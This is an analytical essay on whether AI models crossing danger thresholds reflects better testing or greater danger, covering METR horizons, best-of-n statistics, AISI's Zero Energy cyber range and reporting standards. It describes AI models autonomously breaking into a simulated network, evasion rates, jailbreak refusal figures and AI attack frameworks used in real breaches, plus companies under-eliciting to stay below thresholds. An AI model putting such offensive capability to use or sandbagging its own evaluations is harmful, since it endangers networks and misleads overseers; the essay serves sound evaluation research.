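By May 2026, the tasks in version 1.1 were almost too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model fails few of the tasks in a test, its results give little information about how far its abilities extend.

METR then moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down depends on which of those figures is used for comparison.

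The 27-hour score is just as hard to compare with older ones. GPT-5's score rose 55% when METR changed its test in January. An increase of the same size would raise a score of about 17 hours to 27 with no change in the model. The effect of the harder tasks could be smaller, or they could lower scores, as happened with GPT-4. The only way to tell is to compare the scores of models that METR has measured on both sets of tasks.

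## If only the testing improved, has the danger changed?

Comparing the same models on both sets of METR's tasks would show how much the change of test moved their scores, but not whether the old scores were too low or the new ones too high. The same question arises when an unchanged model crosses a danger threshold. Calling the crossing an artefact assumes that the testers created it and that nothing else happened.

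When better testing moves an unchanged model over a danger threshold, the crossing is an artefact only if testers credited the model with more than a realistic attacker could get from it, which is over-elicitation. Testers may instead have caught up with what attackers could already do, in which case the danger already existed and the old label was wrong. Or attackers may have gained a new technique or cheaper computing, in which case the danger has risen although the weights are the same.

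### Testers catch up with attackers

Help Net Security reported AISI's February 2026 estimates of how well leading models could hack. The estimates assumed a twentieth of the token budget that AISI used in its study with Irregular. The larger budget cost only about $10 an attempt, which any criminal could have paid. If a retest with the larger budget had put one of those models over a threshold, the model would have been just as dangerous the day before the retest.

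A doctor who finds a silent metastasis with a better scan still takes it seriously. Similarly, when a better test shows that an old model crosses a threshold, the developer has been protecting that model as if it were weaker. The developer needs to find out whether anyone misused it in the meantime, and which other models were cleared with the old test. But the crossing is not evidence that AI has become more dangerous since the last report, because the last report's count was too low.

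Whether testers were only catching up depends on what attackers had at the time. If the scaffold was on public sale and an attempt cost $10, the testers were clearly catching up. If ten specialists spent six months building the scaffold inside a laboratory, perhaps only a government could have done the same, and the old label may have been correct for all other attackers.

### A new technique reaches everyone

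On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to software frameworks that let AI agents carry them out, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), developers originally designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to carry out a breach at the European Commission in October.

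Such a framework is a scaffold. A better scaffold can make a downloaded open model more dangerous overnight, even though the model's weights stay the same. This is probably part of what happened in the autumn, although the NCSC did not separate the effect of the frameworks from that of newer models. Some of the rise may also come from better counting, because the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and investigators may have learned to recognise them.

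The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. A capability threshold might not detect such a change, because it measures what a model can do rather than how cheaply it can do it.

Suppose a model breaks into a company's network in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $100. A criminal with $1,000 can make ten attempts, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys 100 attempts and the chance exceeds 99%. Testers who limit the number of tokens would get the same result before and after the price fell, but testers who limit spending would find the same model much more dangerous afterward.

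In these cases the old label was right at first but has gone out of date, so every model that was near the threshold needs a new test, including those the developer no longer sells.

### The luckiest of several scores

Testers can also overstate what a model can do, for example by trying several prompts and scaffolds and reporting the best result. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of ten scores is likely to be one of the luckier ones. Reporting the best result is still good practice if some setups are really better than others, because an attacker would look for the best one too.

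The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. If a model has a true success rate of 50% and makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. Suppose testers try several equally good setups, and the luck in each score is independent and follows a bell curve. With two setups, the best score will exceed the true rate by an average of 1/√π standard errors, or about 0.56, and the gap grows as testers try more.

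| Setups tried | Average excess of the best score (standard errors) | Average excess on this test (points) | Chance that the best score reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 82% |

With ten setups, a model is therefore more likely than not to cross a line five points above its true ability.

The excess is smaller if testers use the same tasks for every setup. An unusually easy set of tasks then raises all ten scores together, so choosing the highest score doesn't add to that part of the luck. If the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 7.7 points to 5.4. The excess is also smaller if the setups differ in quality. When their true success rates vary as much as the luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average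 setup is real. Testers can remove the rest, on average, by running the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

An attacker who copies the luckiest of ten equally good setups will get only that setup's ordinary success rate. Letting a model make ten attempts at the same break-in does help the attacker, because one success is enough.

### A network with no one on guard

Scores can also be too high because the test is easier than the real task. In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the model to find. The models started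 without a login and had to take control of the Windows computers in the company's research division.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 less than one time in twenty. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

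But several conditions helped the models, and Zorz (2026) lists the main ones in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

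Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them. The simulated company had no cloud services or real employees, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to get past.

AISI recommends reading the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner might improve on them. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, because the models met that level's criterion about new attacks on hardened targets. But it acknowledges that the test does not show whether the models could avoid detection or do damage on a live network. The next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start from a foothold inside it.

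"A floor" is a fair description of what the models can do on that network, but their success rate against a defended company could be lower. A rough way to think about a real attack is to multiply three probabilities:

chance of success = chance of a foothold × chance of taking over from there × chance that nobody stops it

Zero Energy mostly measured the middle one. If the other two were 30% and 50% (invented figures), a perfect score on the range would mean a 15% chance against a real company. That would still be alarming. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker who tried one company after another would spend about $1,100 per success.

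The missing defenders may matter more than the router. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate assessment, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short hacking challenges. Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but 52% at evasion, where Sol scored 51%. An alert security team would have tested evasion, which had barely improved. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although Astra later broke into AISI's hardened network every time. The tests were different, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

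Testers have a reason to switch off a model's safeguards, since most of the thresholds concern what someone could draw out of the model, and a thief who stole the weights could remove its refusals. But the safeguards do reduce the danger from ordinary users. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreak attempts for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore be clearly above the threshold while its public version is much less dangerous than its score suggests.

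### Novices in a real laboratory

In biology, test scores can be compared directly with what people achieve with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them.

The results were much weaker at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, they made a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models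 of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, this difference is well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and usually got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

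The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also didn't get the most out of the models. They struggled to get correct genetic sequences, 40% of them never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

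The gap between test scores and laboratory results may therefore exist because the tests overstate what a novice can get from a model, or because this trial understates what a more skilled user could get. Hong and colleagues think both may be true, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

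Whether a high biology score counts as over-elicitation depends on which attacker the threshold describes. Anthropic's lower level assumes an attacker with basic technical training, and most of the participants had less. A graduate who knows which answers to distrust may realistically get a result that a first-year student would not.

### Overdiagnosis, and where the comparison fails

A test can also find a real problem that would never have caused harm, as in overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, in which the patient does not have the disease.

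Prostate cancer is the best-known example. Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low-risk prostate lesions*, reviewed autopsies of men who had died of other causes. One analysis of 29 studies estimated that 5% of men under 30 and 59% of men over 79 had undetected prostate cancer. Among men whose low-risk cancer was monitored but not treated, between 0% and 6% died of prostate cancer within 15 years. Surgery and radiotherapy can cause incontinence and impotence, so many men with low-risk cancers are better off without treatment, and some doctors want to stop calling such growths cancer.

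A lucky score on an AI test is a false positive, because the model lacks the ability the score suggests. Overdiagnosis is more like a model having a dangerous ability that nobody will ever use for harm, perhaps because every likely attacker lacks a laboratory or has an easier method. Safeguards against that ability would have drawbacks and no benefit.

Doctors can rarely tell whether an individual patient is overdiagnosed. They infer overdiagnosis from populations in which diagnoses rise while deaths stay level. The same inference is harder with AI, because there are far fewer models than patients and the worst harms would be rare. Several years without a biological attack would be weak evidence that the models above the threshold were safe.

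The comparison also fails in a more serious way, because better diagnosis does not make patients sicker, whereas attackers can use a published scaffold. The frameworks that worried the NCSC began as software for testing defences. A tester might build a scaffold that no realistic attacker could have made, use it to push a model over a threshold, and then publish the code. The crossing would count as over-elicitation at first, but it would represent a real danger once attackers could use the same scaffold.

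Monitoring is also less reliable for models than for tumours. A doctor who watches a low-risk cancer can still operate if it grows. A company can likewise add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has released.

### Should safeguards follow every crossing?

One view is that a developer should add safeguards after any credible crossing, whatever caused it. Attackers don't care why a model's score went up. They will also go on trying new methods after the testers have finished, so waiting for certainty means waiting until somebody has done harm. In the simplest calculation, safeguards are worthwhile if

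*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the crossing is real, *H* is the harm the safeguards would then prevent and *C* is what they cost. If *H* is 50 times *C*, a 2% chance that the crossing is real is enough.

OpenAI followed this reasoning when it restricted internal work on Astra before further tests had confirmed the Critical rating. If it had waited for those tests, its staff would have spent weeks working on a Critical model under weaker security.

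The opposing view is that false crossings do harm. Better security and monitoring cost money, and users lose access, including people with good reasons to ask about hacking. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and it vets people who want fewer restrictions. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that defenders already cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Many of the attackers the NCSC described were using open models, so stricter limits on OpenAI's models would not have stopped them but might have slowed the people defending against them.

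Supporters of quick safeguards can answer that the best closed models are ahead of what attackers can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the lead in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Restricting a closed model may therefore give defenders some time to prepare. But AISI cautions that this estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

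False alarms can also damage a developer's credibility. The calculation above treats each crossing separately, but if nine in ten turn out to be false, officials and customers may ignore the one that is real. The calculation also depends on *H*, which nobody knows, so someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can use any test result to justify any safeguard.

The disagreement narrows if the response can come in stages. Closer monitoring and tighter security for the weights are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, so a developer can introduce them as soon as a crossing looks credible. Withdrawing a model from sale or cutting off thousands of legitimate users can often wait a few weeks for a repeat of the test. A crossing is credible if it holds up in a fresh run with a setup that a realistic attacker could put together, even if the weights haven't changed since last year.

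### How "only better elicitation" becomes an excuse

When an unchanged model crosses a danger threshold, the testing must have changed, so the company can always call the result "only better elicitation". That is no reason to think the model is safe. But the company has an incentive to say it, because accepting the result would mean paying for new safeguards and admitting that it had sold a dangerous model with too few of them.

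Suppose a company's two-year-old model fails a hacking test with its original scaffold but passes with one that anyone can download. The company announces that the model "has not changed" and leaves its safeguards as they were. The weights are the same, but the model still belongs above the threshold because attackers can use that scaffold too. The company would have a sound objection only if it showed that the result depended on luck or on help that no attacker would have.

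Real flaws in a test can also serve as excuses. A company could dismiss the Zero Energy result by pointing to the router mistake. That mistake helped the models get started, but it does not explain how they then found a route that nobody had planted and took over the research division. The head start would also be realistic if an attacker already had a foothold in a company, perhaps because an employee had opened a malicious attachment.

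Weak elicitation can have the opposite effect and keep a dangerous model below the danger threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. The cheapest run cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token, so the model would probably have scored zero with a limit of 10 million. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

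A company that tried ten equally good setups and reported only the lowest score would understate a model's ability by 7.7 points on the 100-task test, as much as reporting the highest would overstate it. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because staff who hope to release a model may accept a low score without question but look for errors in a high one.

Retesting is sensible, but it can bias the results if a company retests only the models that score above the danger threshold. A model whose true ability lies exactly on the threshold has an even chance of scoring above it on one test. If the company counts a crossing only when a second test agrees, the chance falls to one in four. The company could avoid this bias by also retesting models that score just below the threshold and pooling both results each time.

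## How should a report separate better testing from more dangerous models?

Suppose a company retests all its models fairly and finds more of them above a danger threshold than last year. Readers can't tell whether the models or the testing changed unless the company publishes how it elicited each model's abilities and how its older models performed under the new conditions. In 2025, even unusually detailed reports did not fully describe the elicitation.

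### What developers disclose

Developers publish the results of danger tests in model reports or system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these should report chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers reporting rather than testing, so a company could do well on it by honestly describing a poor test.

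For each test, a developer should at least list its elicitation methods, such as prompt style, any tools or scaffold, and whether testers took the best of several answers. For full credit, it must describe these methods in detail and state the token or time limits. It should also give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and any results under other conditions.

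McCaslin and colleagues include a sample table for an invented model. The model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also raise the token and time limits and take the best of five answers. If the danger threshold were 50%, the model would be below it in the first test and above it in the other two. But the last step changes both the limits and the number of answers, so readers could not tell which change added the final 11 points.

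The STREAM checklist has no item on retesting older models, so a report could get full marks and still leave readers unable to compare it with the previous year's.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included a detailed description of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Developers may have left out elicitation details because those details could help attackers or competitors.

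One of their examples shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The harder version revealed progress that the easier one had hidden, but it would also have moved both models below a threshold of 50%.

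These three reports predate the standard, so they are weak evidence about current practice. Reed and colleagues also thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Academic papers can have similar problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls the result a "publication elicitation gap" and suggests that slow publication, limited access to models and poor reporting may all affect it.

Some assessments from 2026 include more of the information needed for a comparison. AISI reported results on its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, for the older GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the two Astra models, along with token use and the conditions that had made the attack easier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with several others on one test of writing software exploits and gives a 95% confidence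 interval for each. Such comparisons show which model did better on a given test, but not how much changing last year's test would have altered the same model's result.

A company could promise such comparisons in its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). One criterion was whether the company gave good reasons to believe its elicitation was thorough enough to match what attackers might do.

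| Company | Elicitation matched to attackers | Later improvements taken into account | Frequency of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 0% |
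| xAI, Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI ranked first for elicitation but scored zero for how often it would test, so a company can promise thorough elicitation without promising to repeat it. Naver, a South Korean company, had nearly the opposite scores. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to check on progress in fine-tuning and tools. Repeated testing of this kind would catch an unchanged model crossing a threshold.

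The ratings cover written commitments, not what companies do. They are also out of date for Anthropic, which has since dropped its rule about reassessing models after six months of elicitation improvements.

### Comparable scoring and flexible prompts

The most relevant official guidance is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside testers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers score them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

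This flexibility can bias a comparison between old and new models. If testers spend a month tuning prompts for a new model but retest an old one with last year's prompt, they will underestimate the effect of better elicitation on the old model. They will then attribute too much of any rise to the new model. Testers should therefore put similar effort into both.

The Network also advises testers to divide their tasks into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. According to the guide, using the same tasks for tuning and scoring is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Scoring on reserved tasks removes the inflation that comes from trying many setups and reporting the luckiest.

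Scoring a model only on reserved tasks makes the score less precise. If a model has a 50% success rate and testers reserve 25 of 100 tasks, the standard error is ten percentage points, compared with five for all 100. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide to show which side of a threshold most models fall on. To get a standard error of five points while reserving the same share, testers would need 100 reserved tasks and about 400 in total. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

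Testers should also label each version of a test, record every setting and keep full logs. They should note which company served the model, because providers sometimes run the same model with a shorter context window or less precise weights. An old model may seem to have lost ability only because it is running on a different service.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* project. The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. The Network took three design principles from it: comparability, resemblance to real use and cost control.

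But the Network leaves out the interpretation of results, so its guide does not explain how to report a model that has changed level. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents, as well as "uplift" studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. In November, the US agency opened a draft on uplift to public comment until February 22, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current US administration's term for AI.)

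### When can old and new scores form one series?

A bridge run tests the same models with both the old and the new method. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends bridge runs whenever a test of AI agents changes and people want to compare results across versions. If all the models' scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, the test's maintainers may present the old and new results as one linked series, with the versions marked. Otherwise they should treat the two versions as separate tests.

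METR's change of test in January 2026 meets only half of this condition. The seven models with published scores from both versions kept the same order, but the changes in their scores ranged from a 57% fall to a 55% rise. By this rule, a graph should not join the two sets of scores into one line.

Counts would not be comparable even if a new method shifted every score equally. If it adds five points to each score, the ranking stays the same and subtracting five points recovers the old scores, but more models may now be above a fixed threshold. Linking the old and new scores this way is enough to show a trend, but a report that counts models also needs to list the ones that crossed the threshold when the method changed.

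Zhu and colleagues would also rank models tested with the same scaffold separately from complete systems, each with its own scaffold. A bridge run cannot turn one kind of result into the other. They add that applying their argument to safety tests needs further study.

### A procedure for reporting changes of level

No published standard seems to cover everything a reader needs to interpret a rise in the number of dangerous models. The following procedure combines guidance on AI testing with lessons from stage migration in medicine.

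| What the report should do | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State before testing which method will decide the danger level | Choosing the method with the most convenient result |
| Test old models with the new method | Counting reclassified models as progress in AI |
| Test new models with the old method | Crediting progress in AI with crossings that only the new method reveals |
| List every model that changed level, with its margin, uncertainty and cause | Hiding moves in opposite directions, or mistaking luck for ability |
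| Give results for all models together | Being misled when both levels' averages rise or fall |
| Group models by something that testing cannot alter | Comparing groups whose members have changed |
| Give the dates of release and crossing separately | Mistaking earlier detection for a longer period without harm |
| Show scores at several budgets | Mistaking a spending limit for a limit on ability |

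The list of individual models matters because a count shows only the net change. If the number above a threshold rises from four to seven, three models may have moved up, or five may have moved up and two down. In the second case, the two methods classify seven models differently, so readers have more reason to question whether either method is reliable.

Feinstein's group dealt with stage migration by sorting lung cancer patients by their symptoms, which a scan could not change. The closest equivalent for AI may be training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model. A better scaffold can change a model's danger level but not its training compute. If testers use the same method on old and new models with similar training compute and find that the new ones are more dangerous, reclassification cannot be the reason.

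Many developers keep their training compute secret. Training methods also improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Comparing models at equal compute measures this progress but leaves out the effect of larger training runs. A report could also group models by year of release, which is easier to find out and just as hard for testers to change, though it puts small and large models together.

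Besides the release and crossing dates, a report can usefully include the date when the better elicitation became available to attackers. Readers can then tell whether the old label was wrong from the start or became outdated.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that improve themselves, recommends reporting curves of performance against budget alongside final scores. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. The review also recommends repeatedly testing "frozen controls", which are systems that stay the same while others change. If a control's score rises, the test or its conditions must have changed.

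### The 30 models in a full report

The earlier example of 20 old models and 10 new ones shows what such a report would contain. Last year's report put 4 of the 20 old models above the threshold, and this year's puts 13 of all 30 models above it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50%, and each score comes from 400 tasks that testers did not use for tuning. Suppose also that half of the old models and all of the new ones had large training runs.

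| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Models above the threshold** | | |
| 10 old models with small training runs | 0 | 1 |
| 10 old models with large training runs | 4 | 6 |
| 10 new models with large training runs | 4 | 6 |
| All 30 models | 8 | 13 |
| **Average score** | | |
| 20 old models | 30% | 35% |
| 10 new models | 42% | 47% |
| All 30 models | 34% | 39% |

The two annual reports alone would show that the average score rose from 30% to 39%, but the table also shows that the new models added four points and the new method five. This split is the same whichever change is counted first, because the new method adds an average of five points to both old and new models. For the rise in the count of dangerous models, however, the split depends on which method is used as the base.

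The rows for large training runs show that, under each method, the share of large models above the threshold is the same among new models as among old ones. The overall share rose from 35% to 43% under the new method because all ten new models were large. In this example, companies have stopped releasing small models but have not found a way to make large ones more dangerous. This is still bad news, because the new releases added six models above the threshold.

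The report should then list the three old models that changed level.

| Model | Released | Old score | New score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | May 2025 | 44% | 56% | Larger token budget |
| B (large) | August 2025 | 48% | 52% | Unclear, possibly chance |
| C (large) | February 2025 | 31% | 61% | Old software deleted the model's notes |

With 400 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about five points on either side of each score. Models A and C are above the threshold even at the bottom of their ranges, but B could be on either side. B's four-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.5 points if the two tests are independent. B and any models just below the threshold need another test.

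To find the cause of a change, testers can alter one part of the method at a time. If A scores 45% with the new scaffold and the old budget, and 56% once the budget rises too, the budget accounts for most of its gain. The order of the changes can matter, as it did when METR changed both its tasks and its software. Testers should therefore run all four combinations of old and new settings when they can.

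If commercial products kept Model C's notes all along and testers found its new score in November 2026, the public had been using it under the wrong label for 21 months. Model A's label became wrong when attackers could first afford the larger budget.

The report should also list each model's danger level and the company's response in separate columns, so that the company does not use the "likely cause" column as an excuse to leave Model C's safeguards unchanged.

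### Best elicitation for safety, fixed elicitation for trends

A company deciding on safeguards needs to know what a realistic attacker could get from a model now, so it should use the best elicitation such an attacker might have. A researcher asking whether models have become more capable needs to hold elicitation fixed. A single series of scores cannot serve both purposes if the best elicitation keeps changing.

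On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a safety team that looked only at the standard setup would have greatly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who compared the published scores without noticing that the setup had changed would have overestimated how fast models were improving.

However, fixed elicitation will make progress look slower than it is if newer models gain more than older ones from large budgets or from features that the fixed setup leaves out.

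One solution is to retest the old models with the new method and recalculate the whole series. A pathologist in Albertsen's study did much the same by regrading old prostate biopsies to modern standards. The trend then shows what testers now know each model could do. But every improvement in elicitation changes the results for past models, so the report should keep the original figures beside the recalculated ones.

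The report should also say whether it sets a limit on tokens or on spending. A token limit is better for comparing models, but a spending limit accounts for falling prices and better reflects the danger from an attacker with a limited budget.

### Old models that testers cannot rerun

When companies withdraw old models, outside testers such as METR lose access to them. The developer can still keep the weights and run the new test itself. Outsiders can use models with public weights as permanent controls, since no company can withdraw or alter a copy they have saved. But those models may respond to new elicitation differently from the best private ones.

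Saved logs can help when only the scoring has changed, because testers can grade the old answers by the new standard. METR corrected its curves in March 2026 without rerunning any model. But logs cannot show what a model would have done with five times as many tokens, because the model never made those attempts.

When a model can't be retested, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests recording "not evaluated". This is better than dropping the model without comment, which can make a count seem to fall even though it rises among the models given both the old and new tests, as happened with METR's table.

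Old tests also become too easy, as the virology test did when o1 and o3 both scored 59%. A test near its ceiling can still be good enough for counting dangerous models. If the danger threshold is 50% and two models score 95%, both are above it, even if the test can't show which is better. To track a trend in scores, testers need a harder test, and they should introduce it while some models still have middling scores on both. If they wait until every model passes the old test, running the same models on both will reveal little about how the tests compare.

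Retesting also costs money. Attempts in AISI's study of hacking tasks cost around $10 each on average, so having 20 old models attempt 400 tasks once each would cost about $80,000. A large developer could easily pay this, but a small testing organisation might not be able to. Trials with human participants are much harder to repeat. Few organisations could run an eight-week laboratory study like Hong and colleagues' for every old model.

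Testers could save work by retesting only the models that were already close to the threshold. In the example, suppose four of the 16 old models below 50% had scored at least 40%. Retesting those four would find Models A and B but miss C, which scored only 31%. Adding four of the other 12 at random would give a one-in-three chance of including C. Testers could improve the odds by choosing models that used different software or came from different developers, and by retesting the whole group if any of them gained a lot.

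Publishing elicitation details can be unsafe, because attackers could copy the methods testers used to get a model to help with a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The company can usually still publish the size of the gain. A statement such as "A private scaffold added 12 points" is enough for readers to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, though attackers could also infer from it that a better scaffold is worth looking for.

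### Estimating the missing scores

If testers cannot rerun an old model, they can try to estimate its score statistically. The usual approach is to estimate how able each model is and how difficult each task is. In a simple version,

chance of success = 1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 27% chance at one that is a unit harder. If the old and new tests share some tasks, these fix a common scale for difficulty. Testers can then estimate how an old model would have done on the new tasks without running it.

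In its 2026 publication AI 800-3, NIST applied a more elaborate method of this family to 22 leading models on three common tests. The method estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches and showed which tasks were hard. NIST developed it to analyse test results more accurately, not to fill in the scores of withdrawn models.

Such a model can correct for a change of tasks, but correcting for a change of elicitation is harder. The correction works if a new scaffold raises every model's ability by the same amount, but gains vary a great deal between models. A withdrawn model might have gained nothing from a new scaffold, or it might have been another Model C.

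METR's figures show how uncertain the result can be. In its January table, four recent models with old scores but no new ones had horizons between 109 and 173 minutes. For the five recent models with both scores, the new score was on average about 23% higher (geometric mean). Raising the four old scores by 23% would put them all above a line at 120 minutes. But if the average also includes the two old versions of GPT-4, whose scores fell, it becomes a 4% drop, and only one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would stay above the line.

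The recent models are the more sensible choice because they resemble the four without new scores, but the correction can still be far off for a single model. The average gain of the other four recent models predicts a new score of about 160 minutes for GPT-5, while METR measured 214. Testers can check every model in a bridge run this way, by leaving each one out in turn and seeing how well the rest predict its score.

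Comparisons also become less reliable as models grow further apart. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method in which AI judges compare a new model's answers with those of older reference models to predict the new model's capabilities. For early-2026 models answering science questions, the average squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. Taking square roots, the typical error was more than six times as large with the oldest reference models as with the newest.

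Running a small bridge every year is therefore better than connecting tests that are several years apart, but the errors still accumulate. If each annual bridge has an independent standard error of three points, a comparison across four bridges has a standard error of 3 × √4, or six points. A report that uses such estimates should mark them clearly, give their range and leave them out of the main count. If people can still use a model, an estimate near the danger threshold is a reason to run the test on it.
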